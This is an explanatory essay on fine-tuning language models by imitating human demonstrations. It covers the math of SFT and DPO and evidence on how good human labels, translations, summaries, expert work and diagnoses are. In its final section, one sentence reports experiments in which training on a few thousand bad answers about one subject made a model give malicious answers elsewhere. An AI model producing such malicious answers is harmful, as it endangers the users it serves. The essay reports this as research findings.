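# Treating human demonstrations as samples from the ideal policy, and where the assumption breaks

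## The assumption and where it comes from

Developers first pre-train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning is meant to fix this. Its simplest form is imitation, in which people write answers to a set of prompts and the developer trains the model to produce similar answers.

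Training a model to imitate human answers makes sense only if the answers are good. The usual mathematics relies on a stronger assumption, that each answer is a random sample from the ideal policy, which behaves exactly as the developer wants. This is never literally true, because people misread questions, get tired and share misconceptions. But the assumption makes the training problem easy to write down, and it is probably close enough for many prompts.

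### One prompt, three answers

In their mathematical survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026), Zeng, Viano and colleagues use the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer apologises, offers a short explanation and promises a new date. Another tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A third could be just as polite as the apology but advise the student to invent an illness.

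A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every answer y to a prompt x. A language model is a policy. It picks one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The people who supply the answers also have a policy, the demonstrator policy π_H. If nine in ten of them would write the apology and one in ten the invented illness, π_H assigns those answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the brush-off 0. A demonstration is a single answer that one of these people wrote or selected and that the developer gives the model to imitate.

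The ideal policy π* is the distribution of answers the designers want, whether or not any person could produce it. A reward r(x, y) scores an answer by the designers' standard, for example 1 for the apology, 0.4 for the invented illness and 0 for the brush-off. A policy's value, V(π), is its average reward over prompts and the answers it gives. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Zeng and colleagues pair the apology with the brush-off.

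There may be many ideal policies. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions, and that a model needs to produce only one. If the designers care only about reward, any policy that puts all its probability on top-scoring answers is ideal, however it divides that probability among them.

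### What imitation optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights, θ, to raise the probability of the demonstrated answers. Write E_H for the average over prompts and over answers drawn from π_H. The SFT loss is then

L_SFT(θ) = −E_H[ log π_θ(y|x) ]

which is small when the model gives high probability to what people wrote. To see where minimising it leads, compare it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Averaged over prompts,

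KL(π_H || π_θ) = E_H[ log π_H(y|x) ] − E_H[ log π_θ(y|x) ]

= (a term without θ) + L_SFT(θ)

Training changes only θ, so lowering the loss is the same as lowering the divergence. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent any policy, and perfect optimisation, the divergence falls to zero and the model becomes π_H. The calculation uses neither r nor π*.

The student's email shows the effect of that omission. A model that copies the demonstrators gives the apology a probability of 0.9 and the invented illness 0.1, so it has zero divergence from them and a value of 0.94. A model that gives the apology 0.999 and the illness 0.001 has a value of 0.9994, so it is better by the designers' standard. But its divergence from π_H is about 0.37, and further SFT would push it back towards inventing an illness one time in ten.

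The penalty is that large because the negative logarithm grows without limit as the model's probability for something people do write approaches zero. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls the resulting behaviour mass-covering, meaning that the model spreads its probability over everything in the data. Sun considers SFT better suited to closed-ended tasks for this reason. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the same problem in practice. Likelihood training gives a model an incentive to put probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones, and does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones.

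### Three claims in one

Even if the model becomes π_H, a developer can conclude that it behaves well only if three separate assumptions hold.

*Fair sampling* is the claim that the dataset consists of draws from π_H, the demonstrators' distribution, on prompts like those the model will receive in use. *Optimality* is the claim that π_H equals π*, or at least that demonstrators give only the best possible answers. *Realizability* is the claim that some setting of the model's weights reproduces π_H.

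Most problems with demonstrations violate optimality. These include factual slips, careless work, and systematic errors that many demonstrators share, which averaging over more people does not remove. Optimality also fails when the demonstrators are honest and careful but weaker than the model they are training. Realizability fails when the answer is right but depends on knowledge or reasoning that the model does not have. Fair sampling fails when a few unusual people or prompts dominate the data, or when whole kinds of situation are missing. Methods that try to infer π* from the demonstrations of erring people drop the optimality assumption, but they depend more on fair sampling because they have to infer the pattern of the errors from the data.

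Joshi and colleagues separate the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal from the assumption that it belongs to some limited class of policies, known as realizability. A perfect demonstrator may well lie outside that class. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found that SFT matched an expert the student model could represent and fell well short of one it could not. But realizability does not protect against a flawed demonstrator, because a model that can copy its demonstrator exactly can also copy its mistakes.

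### The price of a few bad answers

Suppose fair sampling and realizability hold and only optimality fails. Demonstrators give ideal answers most of the time, but with probability ε they draw from some worse distribution q:

π_H = (1 − ε)π* + εq

Value is an average, so it splits in the same proportions, V(π_H) = (1 − ε)V(π*) + εV(q), and a perfect imitator falls short of the ideal by

V(π*) − V(π_H) = ε[ V(π*) − V(q) ]

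The imitator loses ε times the reward gap between π* and q. When ε = 0.1 and q always recommends the invented illness, the gap is 0.6 and the loss is 0.06. If q always recommends the brush-off instead, the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.1, the maximum for this ε when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This loss is often tolerable, but more data does not reduce it. Ten thousand demonstrations contain about a thousand draws from q, and a million contain about a hundred thousand, so the imitator only learns the one-in-ten rate more precisely from the larger set. The loss also scales with how bad q is. If answers from q are dangerous enough to deserve a reward of −50, the gap is 51 and the imitator loses 5.1 per answer on average, more than five times the reward for an ideal answer. Errors also add up over a conversation. Across ten independent answers, the chance that at least one comes from q is 65%.

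The distribution of the errors over prompts matters even more. Demonstrators have ε = 0.1 if they err at random on a tenth of their answers, or if they are always right on nine-tenths of prompts and always wrong on the rest. The average loss can be the same in both cases, but in the second the imitator is wrong every time on those remaining prompts, so asking it again will not expose the error. Many misconceptions fall somewhere between. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject, as a faithful imitator would.

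*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the general rule that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator, so its ceiling is V(π_H). The rule is exact for a model that has converged on π_H and samples from it, but a developer can sometimes get around it by taking the model's most probable answer instead of sampling. For the student's email, that would give the apology every time, because the bad answer is in the minority. The same method makes things worse on any prompt where most demonstrators are wrong.

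### From steering wheels to chatbots

The assumption is older than language models. Researchers in control and robotics record a skilled person at work, then fit a rule that maps each situation to the action the person took. They call this behaviour cloning. *ALVINN* (1988), a famous early example from driving, described a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. At that stage the network trained on 1,200 simulated road images, with no human demonstrator. The target for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so the targets were optimal by construction.

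The assumption stopped holding when the demonstrations came from a human driver. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on live camera images, using the driver's current steering direction as the correct answer. About five minutes of driving was enough. But a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the demonstrations would not include recovering after drifting to the side. They were therefore not a fair sample of the situations the network would meet in use. To fill this gap, Pomerleau shifted each image sideways to create 14 extra views of the road and corrected the steering direction for each. The driver also made momentary steering mistakes. To keep these from accumulating, the program kept a pool of 200 road scenes and discarded some of the old ones at random as new ones came in. One of the earliest systems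 to learn from a human driver thus already had to compensate for failures of two of the assumption's three claims.

A clone can sometimes be less erratic than its demonstrator. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, review work in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events, and a program turned the logs into decision trees that could fly the plane. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot, because the pilots flew the same flight plan in different ways and their combined logs would have been hard to learn from. The logs were full of spurious actions due to inattention and inconsistency. Pruning the trees seemed to remove the effects of these actions, and the autopilot flew very smoothly. Bain and Sammut call this the "clean-up effect". It depends on the errors being scattered, so that a simple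 rule leaves them out. Pruning would presumably not have removed a bad habit that the pilot repeated on every flight. The clones could also fail entirely in situations outside the training data.

Researchers applied the method to language models with little change. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and collected answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The first of their three training steps was SFT on these answers, which they describe as demonstrations of the "desired behavior".

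Their own account shows why that description is generous. The contractors wrote many of the prompts themselves, but others came from customers, and for those they had to guess what the customer meant. During training the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, whereas in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues write, "this is what we really care about". The instructions therefore made the training target differ from the ideal, even if the contractors followed them without mistakes. After one pass through the data, the SFT model also began to get worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, as measured by its loss. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes anyway, because human ratings of its answers kept improving.

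Theoretical work has tended to keep the strong version of the assumption. Sun defines behaviour cloning with data from an optimal policy, so that every recorded decision is optimal, and marks demonstrated answers with an asterisk, the usual notation for an optimum. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, list as an advantage of demonstrations that they "always" have higher quality and less noise than preference data, though the "always" is hard to defend for real datasets. Zeng and colleagues call the demonstrated response "a golden answer", given by an expert who is typically a person but sometimes a large model. Joshi and colleagues claim only that the learner should do nearly as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's value, which is easier to believe.

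### Learning from comparisons instead

Learning from comparisons avoids the need for optimal demonstrations. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing an excellent one, so people may recognise improvements they could not have written themselves. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers preferred summaries from a model trained on human judgements to the original human-written ones.

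A contrastive objective trains on such judgements by raising one answer relative to another. The standard one is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

where E is the average over the preference pairs. Here π_ref is the starting model, a frozen copy of the model from before contrastive training. The ratio π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since then, and the other ratio does the same for the rejected answer. Subtracting one logarithm from the other gives the gap that training has opened between the two. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the scaled gap into a probability that a person would choose y_w, and the minus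 sign and outer logarithm penalise the model when that probability is low.

β controls how far the model moves from π_ref. It comes from an older objective, in which the developer maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the policy that solves this problem, r(x, y) equals β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so DPO needs no separate reward model. With a larger β, the same difference in reward produces a smaller change in the probabilities.

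At the start of training, both ratios are 1, the gap is zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1, σ gives about 0.53 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

In the standard recipe, the starting model writes both answers and people only label which is better, so no human-written answer is needed. The chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, which is a much weaker requirement than being optimal. The assumption that demonstrations are ideal returns when the developer automatically treats a human demonstration as the chosen answer, as in SPIN, which trains the model to favour the demonstration over its own answer.

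## How good human demonstrations are when measured

Always preferring the human answer, as SPIN does, makes sense only if the human answer is usually the better one. Researchers cannot measure the distance between π_H and π* directly, because they cannot sample from the ideal policy, so they use two substitutes. When a task has a known correct answer, they count how often people give it. Otherwise, they use human judges or automatic metrics to compare human answers with a model's. If the model's answers win, the human answers cannot have been optimal, but human answers that win may still be far from ideal, since they only had to be better than the model's.

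### Differences between demonstrators

The simplest demonstration is a label, where a person picks one answer from a short list. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for learning from annotators of unequal reliability, uses several public datasets that record which worker gave each label. In WikiAttack, 4,048 crowd workers judged whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks, and individual workers' agreement with the correct label ranged from 0.09 to 1.00. In SentPolarity, 203 workers judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, with accuracy from 0.20 to 0.98. WikiToxicity had three possible labels and 4,301 workers, whose agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.94.

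Random guessing on a two-label task matches the correct label about half the time. A worker who scores 0.09 seems more likely to have misunderstood the task, for example by swapping the two labels, than to have been careless. A worker who labelled only a few comments could also land at either end of the range by luck. The ranges give only the extremes, so they don't show how good the typical worker was. For toxicity, the "correct" label is a human judgement, so some of the disagreement may be reasonable. Still, π_H in these datasets is clearly a mixture of very different policies.

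Selection and training seem to narrow the spread in rater quality. Ghiasvand and colleagues included a fourth dataset, GoEmotions, because its 82 trained raters, who sorted Reddit comments by emotion, were of similar quality. But raters of similar quality can still make the same mistakes.

Differences in demonstrators' skill do not always show up in what a model learns. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) graded the people who operated a robot as "better", "okay" or "worse", then trained controllers on demonstrations from different pairs of groups. On Lift, an easy task, the controllers succeeded at least 99% of the time whichever operators they learned from. On Transport, a hard task, two learning methods succeeded 5.3% and 4.0% of the time with demonstrations from the okay and worse operators. When better operators replaced the worse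 ones, those rates changed to 4.7% and 8.7%. Lift was probably too easy, and Transport too hard, for success rates to show much about the quality of the demonstrations.

### Human translations against two models

Translation allows a more direct test, because human and model translations can be scored the same way. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a training method for translation models, ran this test on FLORES-200, a dataset with a reputation for high quality. The test used 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and each of German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. GPT-4 and ALMA-13B, a much smaller model specialised in translation, translated all of them.

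Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then scored the results. Both are neural networks with about 10 billion parameters that rate a translation against the source sentence alone, so they can score the human reference like any other candidate. The table gives the average scores and the share of sentences on which each model scored strictly higher than the human reference.

| Direction | Translation | KIWI-XXL | Beats reference | XCOMET | Beats reference |
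|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | Human reference | 85.31 | | 88.82 | |
| | ALMA-13B | 88.33 | 73.2% | 92.68 | 60.2% |
| | GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79.4% | 94.66 | 54.3% |
| Out of English | Human reference | 87.85 | | 94.42 | |
| | ALMA-13B | 85.62 | 42.2% | 93.07 | 35.5% |
| | GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49.1% | 94.21 | 38.1% |

For translations into English, both models beat the human reference on most sentences. GPT-4's average XCOMET score is almost six points higher than the reference's, although it wins only 54% of the time. A minority of references with very low scores probably accounts for much of that gap. For translations out of English, the references have higher averages on both metrics.

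The difference between the two directions probably comes largely from how FLORES-200 was made. Professional translators translated English sentences into the other languages. In the into-English test, the "human reference" is therefore the original sentence, and the "source" is a human translation of it. Anything the translator added or changed counts against the original.

Xu and colleagues' example of a poor reference shows this happening. The English reference for a Chinese sentence reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." ALMA's translation has Martelly "being selected by the Provisional Electoral Council (CEP)" for the fifth time, and GPT-4's is similar. Xu and colleagues consider the reference flawed because it leaves the abbreviation unexplained. But Michel Martelly was the president of Haiti, and the English sentence most naturally means that this was the fifth electoral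 council under him. The translator who wrote the Chinese sentence seems to have misread the English as saying that he had joined the council five times, and both models translated that mistake faithfully.

The out-of-English rows are therefore the better measure of human translators. Xu and colleagues use a rule of thumb elsewhere in the paper that a difference on either metric must reach 1.24 points to match human judgement 80% of the time. GPT-4 scores 0.55 and 0.21 points below the human translators, which is effectively a tie. ALMA scores 2.23 and 1.35 points below them, so it was probably worse, even though its training included some of the FLORES-200 data.

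Xu and colleagues also scored references from WMT, an annual translation competition whose recent test sets use texts originally written in the source language. GPT-4 outscored those references by less than 0.4 points when translating from English, but when translating into English it led by 2.5 points on KIWI-XXL and 3.6 on XCOMET. The origin of the FLORES-200 sentences therefore cannot explain the whole result, and some genuine human translations into English score worse than GPT-4's.

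These results depend on metrics that were trained to predict human ratings and may favor the kind of text that models write. Xu and colleagues asked four bilingual people to rate translations of 400 Chinese sentences, but only to compare ALMA before and after their new training, and the raters did not score the human references.

### Summaries scraped from news sites

Studies of summarisation disagree more sharply. Two papers from 2023 found human-written reference summaries worse than those written by language models, while one from June 2026 found the human-written ones clearly better. The difference depends heavily on who wrote the references.

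Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, examined CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, two datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples that researchers had long used for training. Both use text from news sites as their references, rather than summaries written for training. The CNN/DailyMail references are the bullet points printed with the articles, and the XSUM references are the bold opening sentences of BBC stories. Crowd workers rated these references below the output of most of the automatic systems in the study. They judged only 37% of the XSUM references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of InstructGPT. Many of the failures could be due to the standard version of XSUM deleting the opening sentence from the article, which leaves any fact that appeared only there without support.

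In terms of the three claims behind imitation, these datasets fail on fair sampling before anyone asks about optimality. The journalists were answering a different prompt. To find out how well people summarise when someone asks them to, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers who had experience with blog posts and similar work. The writers summarised 100 articles from the two datasets in about 50 words each. They earned $4 an article, which at 12 to 15 minutes each comes to between $16 and $20 an hour. Crowd workers then rated a sample of their summaries:

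| Summaries | Share rated faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

A modest fee and a clear instruction thus removed most of the gap between human and model. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, the judges chose the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally often, but they hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.07. Individual judges had stable preferences, but these differed from judge to judge. If readers want different things from a summary, an even split does not mean that a given reader would find the two kinds equally good.

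One of the judges had also written summaries. Like the other freelancers, this person paraphrased the articles heavily, while the model mostly copied phrases from the text. Yet this judge preferred the model's summary 57% of the time. People's demonstrations are therefore an imperfect guide even to their own preferences, which is one reason to collect comparisons as well.

Poor references also distort evaluation. Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference. With the original XSUM references, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to get lower human ratings for faithfulness. When Zhang and colleagues used the freelancers' summaries as references instead, the relationship became positive.

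Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, went further than Zhang and colleagues and concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. They compared human references with summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks, using 50 new documents for each. Two graduate students judged each task, and the annotators preferred the models' summaries on all five. The human references also contained more sentences with claims that the source did not support. In summaries that each covered several news articles, annotators found 62 such sentences in the human references and 5 in GPT-4's. For summaries of computer code, the counts were 46 and 9.

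The human references in this comparison were weak. For the three tasks based on news and dialogue, Pu and colleagues followed the recipes of older datasets, including CNN/DailyMail, so at least some of the references again came from websites. For the cross-lingual task, a graduate student corrected Google Translate's Chinese translations of the English references. Also, most of the supposed errors, 73% for multiple articles and 89% for code, were additions from outside the source. Counting these as hallucinations doesn't distinguish true background knowledge from invented claims.

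### Summaries that took more work

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5) and harder documents. The human references included editors' synopses of Chinese web novels, news articles about scientific papers, abstracts of papers presented in recorded talks, and official summaries of EU laws in 24 languages. Some of these texts were also written for another purpose, but their writers were mostly trying to condense a long document accurately, and many knew the subject well.

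Liu and colleagues had five experts with doctorates rate a set of examples, then tested crowd workers on the same set. Only 167 of 787 candidates matched the experts' ratings closely enough to qualify as judges. Three judges then read each document with six unlabelled summaries, one written by a human and five by models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six overall. The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset.

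When each quality was scored separately, human summaries beat every model on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because judges who give only an overall preference may reward smooth prose and overlook missing content.

Fluency bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges in Liu and colleagues' study also ranked the summaries overall, and the human summaries won that ranking too. The judges may have paid more attention to content because they scored each quality separately and because they had passed a qualifying test that selected people who shared the experts' priorities. The documents were also much harder than a short news story. When the five models acted as judges, the human lead in informativeness on the science articles grew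 from 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers to 0.54 for the longest third. Human summaries also overtook the models' summaries on coherence for the longer papers.

How facts are checked explains another part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues split the summaries into individual claims and had four automatic systems check each claim, first against the source document alone and then against the web as well. With the source alone, the human summaries of science papers scored 0.689 and the models' averaged about 0.74, consistent with Pu and colleagues' findings. When the systems could also search the web, the human summaries scored higher. Science writers often explain a result with background that the paper omits, and most of that background was evidently true. On the other four datasets, the human summaries scored higher under both methods.

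Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models had done badly because the references were already online or because the prompts were poor. For the first, they asked 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries without AI tools, with up to two hours for each. On every dataset, these summaries beat the models' on informativeness and faithfulness by a wider margin than the original references had. For the second, they asked the models to list the main claims first, or to check and revise a draft, which narrowed the human lead but didn't remove it.

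The crowd workers' result suggests that time and instructions matter at least as much as professional status, although 24 summaries per dataset is a small sample. Zhang and colleagues found that people who spent 15 minutes on a news article did about as well as a 2022 model. The workers in the 2026 study, who had up to two hours and could consult books and websites, outperformed much stronger models.

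### Professional work

Most other kinds of writing have no established set of human references, so researchers have to commission one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, did this for 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks, each with a request, any files it needed and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks. The 220 released publicly took an expert almost seven hours each on average.

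Other experts from the same occupation then compared the human product with a model's, without being told which was which. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons, so the experts preferred the human product in just over half. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Graders therefore preferred the human product to GPT-5.5's only about 15% of the time.

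These human demonstrations are about as good as a developer could hope to buy, and they had an advantage because the person who wrote the task usually knew the job behind it, including details the request might leave out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Real requests are often similarly vague, so the headline figures probably overstate how often a model would match an expert at work.

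The figures have other weaknesses. Because ties count as successes, two equally good competitors would each score above 50%. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI built the benchmark and reported the results for its own models. None of this seems large enough to explain a rise from 48% to 85% in well under a year.

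A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to review the cases GPT-5 lost. About 29% of their ratings called the model's work unfit for use, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, meaning it would do real harm. They did not run the same review on the human work that lost, so their results don't show how often highly experienced professionals make dangerous mistakes. A developer would need to know this before copying professionals' work.

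### Medical diagnosis

Diagnoses can be checked against a correct answer, so measuring physicians' accuracy does not depend on a grader's taste. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared a group of generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. Both worked through simulated cases and had to ask for each piece of information. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

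If a developer collected those physicians' answers to the difficult cases as demonstrations, almost two-thirds would be wrong. But the human score depended heavily on working conditions. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) states that the physicians scored only 22% on the 304 journal cases without references. The 36% came from physicians who could use textbooks and the web. In an earlier version of the test, 21 British and American doctors who could not consult colleagues, books or search engines scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

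Even the more generous conditions were unlike those in a hospital. The Korean report cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. Their demonstrations would presumably be better, though the study did not measure by how much. The journal cases are also unusual by design, so the 47% for emergency cases is the more useful estimate of generalists' accuracy. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Other evidence points the same way, however. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study published in *Science* in April 2026 by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

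### Where the human answer deserves first place

The case for treating the human answer as the better one depends on the task and the model it is compared with, and is strongest for summaries of long or specialised documents. Even there, the results of Liu and colleagues imply that automatically marking the human summary as chosen would mislabel between 10% and 34% of preference pairs. Professionals translating out of English were roughly level with the late-2023 version of GPT-4, and paid freelancers writing short news summaries were roughly level with a 2022 model, so in both cases the label would be right only about half the time. Stronger models have since replaced both of these.

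Treating human demonstrations as samples from the ideal policy is wrong more often than right for scraped references. It is also wrong for well-specified professional tasks when the alternative is a model like GPT-5.5, since the expert's work is strictly better in only about one pair in seven. On difficult diagnoses, generalists' answers are too unreliable to imitate, regardless of the model they are compared with. For simple labels, workers vary so widely that a developer should check who supplied the data before relying on any average.

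## What a model learns from flawed demonstrations

A perfect imitator would repeat its demonstrators' errors as often as they made them. Real models can do better or much worse. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but errors that demonstrators share remain. A model can also learn to err in the same situations as people. In some experiments, training a model on a few thousand bad answers about one subject led it to give malicious answers about others.

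### Scattered errors and shared ones

Suppose a model has to sort customers' messages into 12 categories, and 20% of its training labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the right category gets 80% of the labels and each of the others gets less than 2%. If everyone who errs picks the same wrong category, that category gets 20%. With enough data, a model that outputs its most probable option should be right in both cases. But a real model has only a few examples of each kind of message, and wrong labels are much more likely to be the majority among those few when they are all the same.

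Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the effects of two kinds of labelling error. They fine-tuned a small model that reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as the department that should handle it. After training on 2,818 examples with clean labels, the model chose correctly on 86.9% of 1,065 test items. They then replaced some training labels, either with a random wrong option or with the one that a cleanly trained model was most likely to confuse with the right answer.

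| Wrong labels | Type of error | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random | −8.7 |
| 20% | Always the most confusable option | −7.4 |

Random errors reduce accuracy by far less than their share of the data, and shared errors reduce it more than twice as much as the same number of random ones. Each noisy result comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test items to find the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. A language model also wrote all the messages and labels, so the figures may not apply to human labels. When a second model relabelled the test items, it picked the confusable option in 16 of the 33 cases where it chose a different option from the original label, so natural labelling errors seem to be a mixture of random and shared ones.

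### Chess players' mistakes

Chess is a good place to find out whether people make the same errors or different ones, because strong engines can judge every move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band. The bands start at 1100 for the weakest network and 1900 for the strongest, and the average rating on the site is 1525. Maia takes the position and each player's last six moves, and outputs the move a person is most likely to make, without searching ahead.

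| Rating band Maia trained on | Rating band it predicted best | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Conventional engines were worse at predicting human moves, although they play far better chess. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, matched at most 41% of human moves, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched weakened it but did not make it play like weaker people.

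At every rating from 1100 to 1900, every Maia network predicted human chess moves more accurately than the engines Stockfish and Leela. Each network did best close to the rating it had trained on, and Maia's advantage over Leela extended to blunders. If weak players aimed for the best move and missed at random, a strong engine should predict their moves about as well as any other model. Players of similar strength thus seem to share habits, including bad ones, that a model can learn.

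However, human errors are only partly predictable, and Maia predicted human moves less accurately the worse those moves were. *Maia-2* (2024), which uses a single network for all skill levels, reports the same pattern and suggests that bad moves are more random because people are trying to avoid them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues wanted a model that reproduced human play, including its mistakes, as a step towards software that could teach people or work with them, but a developer who trained on the same games hoping for good chess would get the same model.

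### Bugs that programmers overlook

Programmers' mistakes are also partly predictable. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub, on single-statement bugs that programmers had introduced and later fixed. Codex produced the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, investigated how far this depends on having seen the bug in training. They searched Stack-v2, a public collection of code on which several models had trained, for 16,899 pairs of human-written bugs and fixes from Java projects. The collection contained neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%. They then gave each model the code leading up to the faulty line and generated five completions.

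In all four groups, the models wrote the bug much more often than the fix. The tendency was strongest when the training data contained only the bug, and training data with only the fix helped very little. The results were less consistent when measured by the probabilities the models assigned to each version. StarCoder2-7B gave the fix a higher average token probability in 60% of pairs when its training data contained only the fix, and in 38% when it contained only the bug. Comparing the least probable token in each version instead favored the fix in both cases.

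These results do not give an error rate for ordinary code, because every test case is a place where a programmer made a mistake, preceded by the lines that led to it. But the models favoured the bug even when neither version was in their training data, so they had probably learned common habits as well as memorised individual mistakes. The bugs that reached the training data without their fixes were also unusually hard to spot, surviving an average of 14,152 commits (recorded changes to the project), compared with 6,169 for all the bug-and-fix pairs.

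### Errors that depend on the prompt

An imitator learns π_H(y|x), so it learns how often people err on each kind of prompt, not just overall. If 10% of the writers in a dataset are careless and get half their answers wrong, while the others get 2% wrong, then 6.8% of all answers are wrong. But if a document contains one wrong answer, there is a 74% chance that its writer is careless and a 37% chance that the writer's next answer is wrong. A model that predicts such documents well should therefore make more mistakes after seeing a wrong answer, even when it can answer correctly. A better model should use this cue more accurately.

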